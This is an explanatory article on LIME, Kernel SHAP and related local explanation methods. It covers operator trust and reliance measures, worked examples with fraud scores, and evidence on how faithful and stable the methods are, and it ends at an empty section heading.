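# Local explanations and operator trust: what LIME and similar methods do and do not deliver

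## What it means for an operator to trust an AI recommendation

Many organisations now give an AI model's recommendations to a person, the operator, who makes the decision. A bank's model marks a card payment as probable fraud, and an analyst blocks the payment or lets it through. A hospital's model suggests a diagnosis, and a doctor accepts it or orders more tests. Operators usually cannot follow such a model from input to output, so some tools show the few inputs that counted most next to the recommendation, each with a weight for how strongly and in which direction it pushed the output. A list of this kind is a local explanation because it accounts for only one output, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all cases. The two can differ a good deal. For example, the size of a payment might be the strongest fraud signal across all of a bank's payments but play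 no part in the flag on one small purchase.

The best-known method for producing these lists is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs for cases similar to the one being explained. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with the example of a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. The doctor is also shown that "sneeze" and "headache" counted towards flu and "no fatigue" counted against it, and can use medical knowledge to judge whether those are sensible grounds for the diagnosis. The paper acknowledges that this only works if the explanation is faithful to the model and the doctor can understand it.

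Ribeiro and colleagues also distinguished between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in service. A user can have one kind of trust without the other. They mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. A model that had learned to use the ID number could give plenty of correct predictions on that data, and a doctor could do well by accepting them, but no hospital should install it. They proposed explaining a single prediction to help users decide whether to trust it, and explaining a representative selection of cases to help them decide whether to trust the model. An operator in the middle of a shift mostly has to decide, again and again, whether to act on a particular recommendation.

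### Attitude and action

Ribeiro and colleagues started from the concern that people will not use a model they do not trust. Researchers who study autopilots and industrial control systems had seen people trust automation too much as well as too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. It also describes paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Both the crew and the mill operators needed trust that matched what their equipment could do.

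Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of following the advice or leaving the automation switched on. Lee and See link the two through a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere. An operator who trusts a system may still not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts the bank's adviser but still concludes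 that following the advice is the best option available.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while a 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman treats it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. *Trust Us*, an analysis of these two definitions, the ones researchers cite most, proposes that a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. On this account, an analyst might hold the same opinion of a fraud model all day and yet intend to follow it on a small payment but not on a very large one.

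The distinction between trust and reliance determines what a study can claim to have measured. Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude. Schemmer and colleagues, for instance, asked participants to rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI." Users' decisions show reliance instead, so *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), a study of software developers, does not count accepted code suggestions as a measure of trust. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), on AI financial advice, recommends measuring trust and reliance separately, and observing what users do with the advice as well as asking what they intend to do.

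People can rate two chatbots differently without that difference carrying over into their choices. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that had so far argued for either the right answer every time or the wrong answer every time. In one experiment, participants who never learned the correct answers rated the two chatbots differently for deceptiveness. But on the last question, the chatbot with the bad record persuaded them 48% of the time and the one with the good record 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

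Appropriate reliance usually means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Lee and See add two terms for the attitude behind these errors. Trust has good calibration when its level matches the system's capability, and good resolution when large changes in that capability produce large changes in trust. An operator who trusts an 80% accurate model "about 80%" on every case has good calibration but no resolution, and will catch the model's mistakes only by luck. A local explanation should help with resolution because it differs from case to case.

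### Answer, see the advice, answer again

When an analyst's final answer matches the AI's, that answer alone doesn't show whether the advice changed the analyst's mind or the analyst already agreed. Researchers therefore borrowed the judge-advisor design from older work on human advice. The participant (the "judge") sees the case and answers unaided, then sees the advice, with or without an explanation, and answers again.

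Schemmer and colleagues built their two measures on this sequence. They set aside every case in which the person's first answer already matched the AI's, because advice that merely confirms an answer reveals nothing about whom the person relied on. In a two-choice task, that leaves two kinds of disagreement and one measure for each:

- RAIR (relative AI reliance) covers the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right. It is the number of those cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, divided by the number of all such cases.
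- RSR (relative self-reliance) covers the cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong. It is the number of those cases in which the person kept their own answer, divided by the number of all such cases.

Both range from 0 to 1, and someone who judged every disagreement correctly would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will do this in practice, partly because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot.

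Many studies report a simpler figure, the agreement rate, which is the share of all cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. This rate is easy to collect, but it mixes good and bad reliance and includes cases in which the person relied on the AI little or not at all.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, an analyst labels 100 cases as "fraud" or "not fraud". The AI is right in 80 of them and the analyst, working alone, in 60. Both are initially right in 50 cases and wrong in 10. In those 60 cases the AI's advice matches the analyst's initial answer, and the analyst keeps it. They disagree in the other 40 cases, where the AI is right in 30 and the analyst in 10.

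Without explanations, the analyst switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 30 cases where only the AI was right, and keeps their own answer in 6 of the 10 where only the analyst was right. Adding the 50 cases where both were right from the start gives 71 correct final answers. The final answer matches the AI's in 79 cases, made up of the 60 original agreements, the 15 correct switches and 4 mistaken ones. The bank then adds a list of weighted inputs to the screen. The analyst now switches in 24 of the 30 cases and keeps their own answer in only 3 of the 10.

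| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good switches (of 30) | 15 | 24 |
| Right answers kept against wrong advice (of 10) | 6 | 3 |
| RAIR | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| RSR | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Agreement with the AI | 79% | 91% |
| Final accuracy | 71% | 77% |

Suppose the analyst's trust score on a questionnaire also rises. The analyst now catches 3 of the AI's errors, down from 6, and accuracy, at 77%, is still below the 80% the AI would have scored unchecked. But the bank will probably call the explanations a success, because trust, agreement and accuracy have all risen.

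The analyst's accuracy rose because they followed the AI more often, without getting better at judging when it was right. Without explanations, the analyst followed the AI in 50% of the disagreements where it was right and 40% of those where it was wrong. Explanations raised both figures by 30 points, to 80% and 70%. This improved accuracy only because the AI was right in three out of four disagreements. The explanations led to nine extra corrections and three lost right answers, so the bank is financially worse off if giving up a right answer costs more than three times as much as missing a correction.

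In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusion from each source. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the combined advice more, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether its sources agreed or not. They got no better at telling good advice from bad. Mishra and colleagues point out that team accuracy alone cannot show whether people are judging the advice better or just following it more.

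### Disputes over the measures

RAIR and RSR improve on agreement, but they still grade each decision by whether the advice turned out to be correct. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that grading by outcome leads to contradictions, as it does for the invented analyst. With explanations, the analyst scores below the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance. But in 17 of the 23 remaining errors, the analyst ended up with the AI's wrong answer, which suggests too much reliance.

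Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, had already proposed judging the strategy instead of the outcome, so that deferring to the AI is appropriate when it is expected to perform better than the person, even if it turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues turn this idea into a calculation. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer, given that it differs from their own. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and weighs it perfectly. They divide the person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

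Applying the method to the analyst requires assuming that something in each case file would show an ideal reader who is right. That reader would take the AI's side in 30 of the 40 disagreements and score 90. Without explanations, the analyst took the AI's side in 19 and scored 71. Someone who took its side equally often, but always in the best cases, would score 79. The analyst therefore lost 11 points by following the AI too seldom and 8 by choosing the wrong cases. With explanations, the analyst took the AI's side 31 times, for a best possible score of 89, and lost only 1 point to the overall level of reliance but 12 to choosing the wrong cases. The explanations brought the analyst's overall reliance close to the ideal level but did not help the analyst judge which recommendations to follow.

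The result depends heavily on the assumption about the case files. If nothing in the files reveals the AI's errors, the ideal policy is to follow it every time and score 80, which makes the same analyst underreliant instead of slightly overreliant. Schemmer and colleagues make the same point about random errors. In real data the ideal score is hard to determine, particularly when every case is a different piece of text, and Guo and colleagues can only give upper and lower estimates. It is still informative to separate how often people follow the AI from which cases they follow it on. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on law-school admission questions by Bansal and colleagues, who had blamed overreliance for the failure of explanations to improve results. Participants did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from following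 it on the wrong questions.

Another problem with the judge-advisor design is that asking for a first answer may change the second. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on predicting re-arrest, in which some participants committed to an estimate before seeing the AI's and others saw it straight away. Those who answered first came closer to the ideal level of reliance on the AI, though they were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. An operator who sees the case and the recommendation together is in the same position as the second group, so a two-step experiment may overstate how close that operator comes to the ideal level.

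Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured it with behavioural data. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 overreliance, 10 RAIR, 9 RSR and 8 the agreement rate. Studies also calculated overreliance differently. Ten used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, even when the person had made the same mistake unaided. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues and left those cases out. For the invented analyst, explanations raise overreliance from 70% to 85% on the traditional count, and from 40% to 70% on the other. Schemmer and colleagues also reserve "appropriate reliance" for a team that outperforms both the person and the AI working alone, which the analyst does not achieve in either condition.

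All of these measures require a single recommendation with a known right answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that the measures suit chatbots poorly, because a chatbot's influence builds up over many turns and its replies can be partly right. The measures suit a fraud flag or a suggested diagnosis much better. The more immediate problem for operators is that 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay people or crowd workers, and many set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

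## How LIME explains a single decision

A fraud analyst might see "new country +0.54" next to a flagged payment. The number is a weight from the surrogate, the simple linear model that LIME fits for that one payment. To fit it, LIME runs the fraud model on altered versions of the payment and records the scores. It doesn't need access to the fraud model's internals, so it works with any model that takes an input and returns a number.

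The procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues published has six steps:

1. Translate the case into parts that a person can read. The parts of an email are its words, the parts of a photograph are patches of similar pixels, and the parts of a row of measurements are ranges such as "amount over £400". The model itself may work on something quite different, such as strings of numbers that represent words.
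2. Make altered copies of the case, or samples, by switching parts off at random.
3. Run the model on every sample and record its score.
4. Weight each sample by how close it is to the original case.
5. Select K parts, where K is small enough for a person to read the whole list.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded scores from those K parts. Its weights are the explanation.

### The formulas

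LIME looks for a surrogate that imitates the model well near the case and is still simple enough to read:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the case and f is the model, so f(x) might be the probability of fraud. G is the family of surrogates that LIME considers, usually linear models, and g is one member of it. The loss L measures how badly g approximates f near x, and Ω(g) measures how complex g is. "Argmin" means the g with the smallest total of L and Ω(g), and that g is the explanation, ξ(x).

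The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the samples:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each sample appears in two forms. z′ is a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every part still on and a 0 for every part switched off, and this is what the surrogate takes as input. z is the same sample in the form the model needs, for instance the email with those words deleted. The term in brackets is the gap between the model's score and the surrogate's. LIME squares the gap and multiplies it by πₓ(z), the sample's closeness to the original case:

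πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the sample and the case, and σ is the width, which sets how quickly closeness falls off with distance. The case itself has a closeness of 1. A sample at distance σ counts 0.37 times as much as the case, and one at twice that distance counts 0.02 times as much. With a small σ, the surrogate has to match the model only on near-copies of the case, while with a very large σ, all samples count about equally. No width is obviously correct, and the choice can change the explanation a good deal.

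For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues used Ω as a hard limit, setting it to zero if the surrogate uses at most K parts and to infinity if it uses more. Trying every set of K parts would take far too long, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words out of 100. They instead chose the parts with the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so leaves most of them at exactly zero. They then fitted the weights for the chosen parts by least squares.

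The standard LIME package works a little differently. According to its documentation, by default it adds parts one at a time if the user wants six or fewer, and otherwise fits all the parts at once and keeps those with the largest effects. It then uses ridge regression, which mildly penalises large weights. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found that this penalty makes virtually no difference to the result with the default settings for tables.

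### A worked example

Suppose a fraud model takes three flags as input: A (the payment comes from a new country), B (the amount is large) and C (it is night-time). One payment has all three flags and scores 0.90. Three flags have only eight combinations, so LIME can run the model once on each. Here D² is the number of flags removed, and σ² is 1. The last column gives the fitted surrogate's scores.

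| Flags on | Flags removed (D²) | Closeness | Model's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| A, B | 1 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| A, C | 1 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| B, C | 1 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| A | 2 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| B | 2 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| C | 2 | 0.14 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| None | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.22 |

The surrogate that minimises the weighted squared error is, to two decimal places:

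g = −0.22 + 0.54·A + 0.49·B + 0.07·C

The analyst would see "new country +0.54, large amount +0.49, night-time +0.07". This list omits the intercept of −0.22, which is the surrogate's score for a payment with no flags.

A reader can check the 0.54 by hand. Switching A on raises the model's score by 0.65 if B and C are both on, by 0.70 if only B is on, by 0.20 if only C is on and by 0.15 if neither is on. The closeness weights give these four increases shares of 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%, and their weighted average is 0.54. So the new country matters a great deal when the amount is also large and little when it isn't, and the 0.54 averages over both situations.

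The list does not show how the flags combine. In the model, a new country alone raises the score from 0.05 to 0.20, and a large amount alone raises it to 0.15, but the two together raise it to 0.85. A linear surrogate has no term for a combination of flags, so it splits the joint effect between the two. This makes each flag look strong on its own, and the negative intercept partly offsets the inflated weights. The surrogate is therefore close to the model for the actual payment, at 0.87 against 0.90. When both flags are off, however, it gives −0.15, which is impossible for a probability, while the model gives 0.10.

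This could mislead an analyst who uses the list to reason about the payment. Suppose the customer has told the bank about a holiday abroad, so the analyst discounts the new country by subtracting 0.54 from 0.90. That leaves 0.36, which might still look suspicious, but the model's own score without the flag is 0.25. If the analyst also subtracts 0.49 because the customer often makes payments of this size, the result is below zero.

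The software also reports R², the share of the weighted variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces. In this example R² is 0.92, which looks like an excellent fit because the largest errors fall on samples with very little weight. Surrogates for real models often fit less well. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) reports a median R² of 0.545 across 120 predictions of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained to predict income from census data. The median rose to 0.62 with the software's default settings for numerical measurements. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, and suggested showing the user an estimate of the fit.

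The closeness weights also affect the numbers. If all eight samples count equally, the weights for the same payment and model become 0.43 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.08 for C. The weight on A falls because the four increases now count equally, so the two small ones count for more than before. The surrogate also fits the actual payment less well, with a score of 0.79.

### Text, images and tables

The three versions of the software differ mainly in what they treat as a part and in how they switch it off. These are the defaults:

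| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| A part is | a word, wherever it occurs | a patch of similar pixels | the quarter of the data in which a measurement falls |
| To switch it off, LIME | deletes the word | fills the patch with its average colour | draws a value from another quarter |
| Samples per explanation | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | cosine | cosine | Euclidean |
| Parts shown | 10 | 5 | 10 |

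The text version is the easiest to follow because the model can still process a text after a word is deleted. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on the test posts. For one post, the words with large weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. By default, the software treats all occurrences of a word as one part. For models that depend on word order, a user can make each position a separate part.

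Removing a feature is harder to define for images. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) applied LIME to a photograph that a neural network labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. The software divided the photograph into 11 patches, and the two most important had weights of 0.4 and 0.3. When Sokol and Flach covered everything except the first of these patches, the probability was still 77%. Uncovering the second raised it only to 81%, although a reader would expect a much larger rise from its weight of 0.3. In the fraud example, two flags had more effect together than apart. Here the first patch was nearly enough on its own, and again the weights did not show this.

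Part of the problem is that filling a patch with its average colour often leaves the outlines of objects visible. When Sokol and Flach painted the covered patches black instead, the network's top two labels became Siberian husky and chihuahua. The weights therefore depend on how the software fills the covered patches.

The image software also uses a slightly different formula for closeness, the square root of the one above, with a width of 0.25. Cosine distance compares the sample's row of ones and zeros with the original's row of ones. A sample with half its patches covered then counts 0.50 as much as the original, and one with three quarters covered counts 0.14 as much. LIME fits a separate surrogate for each label, because a patch can count towards one label and against another. Ribeiro and colleagues produced three explanations for a picture to which the network gave a 32% probability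 of showing an electric guitar, 24% an acoustic guitar and 21% a Labrador. The explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard.

Most operators who work with fraud scores or patient records would get LIME's version for tables, which differs most from the idea of switching parts off. Garreau and von Luxburg describe its default steps for numerical measurements. The software divides the training data for each measurement into four bins, each holding a quarter of the cases. To make a sample, it picks a bin at random for each measurement and draws a value from that bin, using a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. The surrogate receives a 1 for each measurement whose bin matches the original case and a 0 for the others.

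On average, then, a sample falls outside the original's bin on three quarters of its measurements. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out that this makes the samples more global than local, and that the closeness weights have to compensate. By default they do so only weakly. The documentation gives the width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. It follows that a sample in a different bin on every single measurement still counts 41% as much as the case itself, however many columns the table has. (Garreau and von Luxburg write the default as the square root of 0.75 times the number of columns, which would make it 51%.)

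Any two payments that fall into the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random variation between samples. If one bin runs from £100 to £400, the surrogate treats payments of £101 and £399 as identical, even if the model treats them differently. The software also draws each measurement independently of the others, so it may run the model on a 20-year-old customer whose account has been open for 30 years. The model's training data probably included no such customer, but the resulting score still helps to determine the weights.

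### What a weight means

For a flag or a word, a weight is the change in the surrogate's score when that part is present instead of absent. For a binned measurement, the comparison is with the other three bins. If all samples count equally, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the weight reduces to the model's average score over samples in the same bin as the case, minus its average over samples in the other bins. A weight of +0.12 on "amount over £400" would mean that the model scored such samples 0.12 higher on average than the others. If the user turns binning off, the weight is instead a slope, as Patel explains, giving the change in the score for each standard deviation of the measurement in the training data.

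A weight describes how the model responds to its inputs, not what causes an outcome in the world. Removing the new-country flag may change the fraud model's score, but it doesn't change whether the transaction is fraudulent. A thief who uses a stolen card in its owner's home town doesn't trigger the flag but still commits fraud. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that most feature attributions are associations. Treating them as causes requires assumptions about how the data were generated, which researchers rarely state and which hold even less often.

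A weight of 0.54 also doesn't mean there is a 54% chance that the payment is fraudulent or that the model is right about it. LIME calculates the weights from the model's scores, without using true outcomes, so it would produce the same list whether the flagged payment was fraudulent or honest. For the same reason, the weights don't measure the model's accuracy. If fraudsters changed their habits tomorrow and the model began to miss most of them, its eight scores and the three weights would stay the same. To use the list to judge the model's advice, the analyst needs other knowledge, such as the customer's travel plans.

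### How Kernel SHAP changes the sample weighting

SHAP, the main alternative to LIME, takes its weights from Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Each player receives the average amount they add over all the orders in which the players could join. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proved that LIME's regression yields exactly these values if it drops the complexity term and replaces the closeness weight with (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where M is the number of parts, s is the number left on, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s parts out of M. LIME gives a sample less weight the more parts it has lost, whereas this version, called Kernel SHAP, gives the most weight to samples with nearly all or nearly none of their parts and the least to those in the middle. With ten parts, a sample that keeps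 one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a sample that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014. The formula gives infinite weight to the sample with every part and the sample with none, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both.

For the fraud payment, this gives A 0.42, B 0.37 and C 0.07, starting from a base of 0.05. Before rounding, the four numbers add up to exactly 0.90, the model's score, whereas LIME's surrogate gave 0.87. This makes a SHAP list easier to read as a breakdown of the score, but the list still does not show the combination of A and B. If the amount is not large, the remaining unrounded SHAP numbers add up to 0.53 and the model gives 0.30, so for this sample SHAP is further off than LIME, which gave 0.39. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, an early 2016 report on the link between the two methods, also found that the choice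 of weighting significantly affects how they divide non-linear effects among the features.

Kernel SHAP usually fills in a missing measurement with values from real cases, known as the background data, and it does not bin measurements as LIME does. Patel used 40 such cases, which meant running the model 40 times for every sample. Sarpong and Commey argue that all methods of this kind depend on some choice about what a feature's absence means, and that anyone who reports the weights should state that choice.

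### Picking cases that represent the model

To help users judge a whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed explaining a representative selection of cases. Their method, SP-LIME (submodular pick LIME), selects a small number of cases, up to a budget B, whose explanations cover as many of the important features as possible without repeating each other.

SP-LIME first runs LIME on a large set of cases and records the absolute value of every weight in a table with one row per case and one column per feature. A feature's importance is the square root of its column total, so features that help to explain many cases score highly. The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations. Finding the set with the highest coverage is too slow for large collections, so SP-LIME repeatedly adds the case that increases coverage most. This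 shortcut guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

Suppose there are four payments, and every feature listed in an explanation has a weight of 1. The explanation for payment 1 lists country and amount, payment 2's lists country, amount and night-time, payment 3's lists country and night-time, and payment 4's lists a new device and a new card. Country appears three times, so its importance is √3, or 1.73. Amount and night-time each have an importance of 1.41, and the device and the card each have 1. SP-LIME picks payment 2 first, with a coverage of 4.56. Payment 2 already covers every feature in payments 1 and 3, so SP-LIME picks payment 4 next.

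Coverage depends on the features in the explanations, not on whether the predictions were right, so SP-LIME doesn't specifically select the model's mistakes. A fault that involves a rare feature may appear late in the list, or not at all if the budget is small. Ribeiro and colleagues left the image version for later work because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

### Computing time

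Running the model on the samples takes up most of the time needed for an explanation. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples, to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees. Explaining one prediction by Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took about 10 minutes.

With a small model and fewer samples, LIME now takes a fraction of a second. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) reports 0.03 seconds per explanation with 50 samples and 0.11 seconds with 500, using a re-arrest dataset and a 24-core processor. In *Rule of Thumb* (2026), LIME took 2,310 seconds to explain 7,896 predictions of a credit model with 1,000 samples each (about 0.3 seconds per prediction). SHAP took 522 seconds to explain the same predictions.

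Larger models are still slow to explain. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) timed LIME and Kernel SHAP on a predictor built around a tabular foundation model, a large network that can make predictions from a new table without further training. On two A100 data-centre graphics processors, LIME took 14.6 seconds per case and Kernel SHAP took 53.7 seconds. LIME used only 500 samples, at about 29 milliseconds each, which is roughly the time the predictor needs for a single case. At the software's default of 5,000 samples, a LIME explanation would take nearly two and a half minutes.

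Kernel SHAP was slower than LIME in that test, but SHAP was faster in *Rule of Thumb*. Which method is faster depends on the settings and the speed of the model. Each of Patel's Kernel SHAP explanations required 60,000 model outputs but took only about 2.5 seconds, because the random forest was so fast.

Other methods are faster for some models. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP that works only on decision trees and collections of them, was faster than LIME in the tests reported in *Local MDI+* (2025). Those tests had to use datasets cut to 2,000 cases because LIME could not process the full ones. Eisenberg and colleagues also tested explainers that learn in advance to produce the weights. These produced a prediction and its explanation together in about 27 milliseconds, after a setup of roughly 40 to 70 seconds for each dataset.

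An analyst who opens a few flagged payments an hour would hardly notice a wait of 0.3 seconds, but waiting 15 seconds for every payment would be a nuisance. The bank could shorten the wait by computing explanations before the analyst opens the case, or by using fewer samples, though the weights would then vary more from one run to the next. SP-LIME takes much longer because by default the software explains 1,000 cases to pick 5, which would take about 5 minutes at the credit model's speed and about 4 hours at the foundation model's.

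## Whether the explanation describes the model

An operator who judges a recommendation by its explanation needs the explanation to describe the model accurately. Researchers call this fidelity, and the best-known evidence of LIME's fidelity comes from the paper that introduced the method. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to label book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. They limited each model to ten words per review, so they knew which words it had used. LIME then listed ten words for each test review, and on average its lists contained over 90% of the words the model had used.

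This was an easy test. A list of ten was long enough to include every word the model had used, and wrong words on the list did not lower the score. If a decision tree had used four words, LIME could list those four plus six irrelevant ones and still score 100%. The score also didn't measure whether each weight had the right size or sign. Logistic regression is close to the linear form of LIME's surrogate, and deleting a word from a review is cleaner than removing a measurement from a patient's record. Ribeiro and colleagues also used 15,000 samples per explanation, three times the software's default, and tuned LIME's settings on the data.

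Another experiment in the same paper did test the weights, on four kinds of model, including a random forest of 1,000 trees. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy and checked whether removing them would change each prediction. A simulated user answered the same question from the explanation alone by removing those words from the surrogate, much as a fraud analyst discounts a flag. LIME scored higher than three other methods for every model, although one of the three picked its words at random.

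Some mathematical results also support LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that if the model is linear and LIME draws enough samples, each LIME weight is proportional to the model's coefficient for that feature. Features the model ignores get a weight of zero, apart from random noise, even if the model is not linear. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports meaningful explanations for linear models and simple decision trees, and *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) does so for linear models and elementary shape detectors. But people can often understand models this simple without LIME, and LIME can go wrong even on some of them.

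### Random samples

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same case give slightly different weights. This matters most when several features have similar weights and only one can take the last place on a short list. Suppose two features would have weights of 0.10 and 0.09 with unlimited samples, but random error typically shifts each by 0.02. If the list has room for only one of them, it will show the weaker one in about 36% of runs.

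Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, measured this on artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and in each region a different set of three features determined the answer. They trained a random forest on the data, picked one case from each region and ran LIME on it 100 times. Different runs chose different features. In several regions LIME also favoured the features that divided the data into regions over the ones that mattered inside the region. When Zhang and colleagues drew the samples for one of these cases from a range a tenth as wide, LIME found the three local features. (They took the right features from the rule that generated the data, and the forest may have learned something slightly different.)

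LIME was much steadier on some real data. For one newsgroup post, it selected the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in all 100 runs. It also kept selecting the same five features for two criminal defendants whom a risk model had rated high risk. Zhang and colleagues took this consistency as a reason to trust the explanations of the risk model. But consistent runs only show that the random error is small. An explanation can be wrong in the same way every time, as when LIME kept selecting the features that divided the artificial data.

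Drawing more samples reduces the noise, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples and about four times as long.

A narrow width makes the noise worse because most samples then count for almost nothing. With 20 flags, a typical sample loses ten, and at a width of 1 its closeness is only 0.00005. *GLIME* (2023) proves that LIME's weights stabilize once the number of samples exceeds a bound that grows at least 16-fold with each extra feature. The bound also includes a factor that rises from 55 at a width of 1 to about 9 million at a width of 0.5. It covers the worst case, and LIME often needs far fewer samples. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments on linear models with 10 and 20 features, results from 5,000 samples at the wide default setting closely matched the theory.

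### Kernel width and bins

Even with unlimited samples, the weights depend on LIME's settings. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived the weights that a slightly simplified LIME for tables converges to when the model is linear. Each weight is the model's coefficient for a feature multiplied by the difference between the feature's average value among samples in the same bin as the case and its average among samples in all the other bins. Both averages count samples closer to the case more heavily.

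This difference is zero when the samples below the bin balance those above it. The feature then gets no weight, however strongly the model depends on it. Changing the width can create this balance by accident, because it changes how much the distant samples count.

Garreau and von Luxburg showed the effect of the width on a model with ten features that used only two, with coefficients of 10 and −10. At a width of 1, LIME gave these features weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although they were equally important to the model. At a width of 0.53, the second weight vanished but the first did not. Garreau and von Luxburg concluded that users should not read too much into the size of the weights. They also found that the surrogate's score for the case being explained is usually wrong, even though the model is linear.

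The standard software calculates closeness slightly differently, and Garreau and von Luxburg later showed that the width used in this calculation has no effect on the weights for a linear model. The number of bins does affect them. Suppose payments are spread evenly between £0 and £1,000 and a model's fraud score rises by 0.001 with every pound. With the default four bins, a payment of £520 falls in the bin from £500 to £750. The average payment is £625 in that bin and £458 across the other three, and this difference of £167 gives the amount a weight of +0.17. A payment of £480 falls in the next bin down and gets a weight of −0.17. With five bins, both payments fall in the middle bin and both weights are zero.

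The model treats the two payments almost identically, and for both, a larger amount would raise the score. An analyst who sees the four-bin charts would conclude that the amount counted towards fraud in one case and against it in the other. The weights correctly compare the bins, but few readers would interpret them that way. In an experiment with ten features, Garreau and von Luxburg also brought all ten weights close to zero by moving from four bins to five.

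The width also matters for nonlinear models in the standard software. Garreau and von Luxburg trained such a model on measurements of wine and found that the weight of one feature changed sign as they varied the width. They recommend a large width, which avoids the range where weights vanish or change sign, and consider the default satisfactory. Zhang and colleagues' experiment favours a narrow neighbourhood, because LIME found the local features only when it sampled close to the case. Users must therefore choose between a narrow neighbourhood with noisy or vanishing weights and a wide one with steadier weights that are less specific to the case. The wide default may be one reason some professional analysts have complained that LIME's explanations barely vary.

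### Samples unlike any real case

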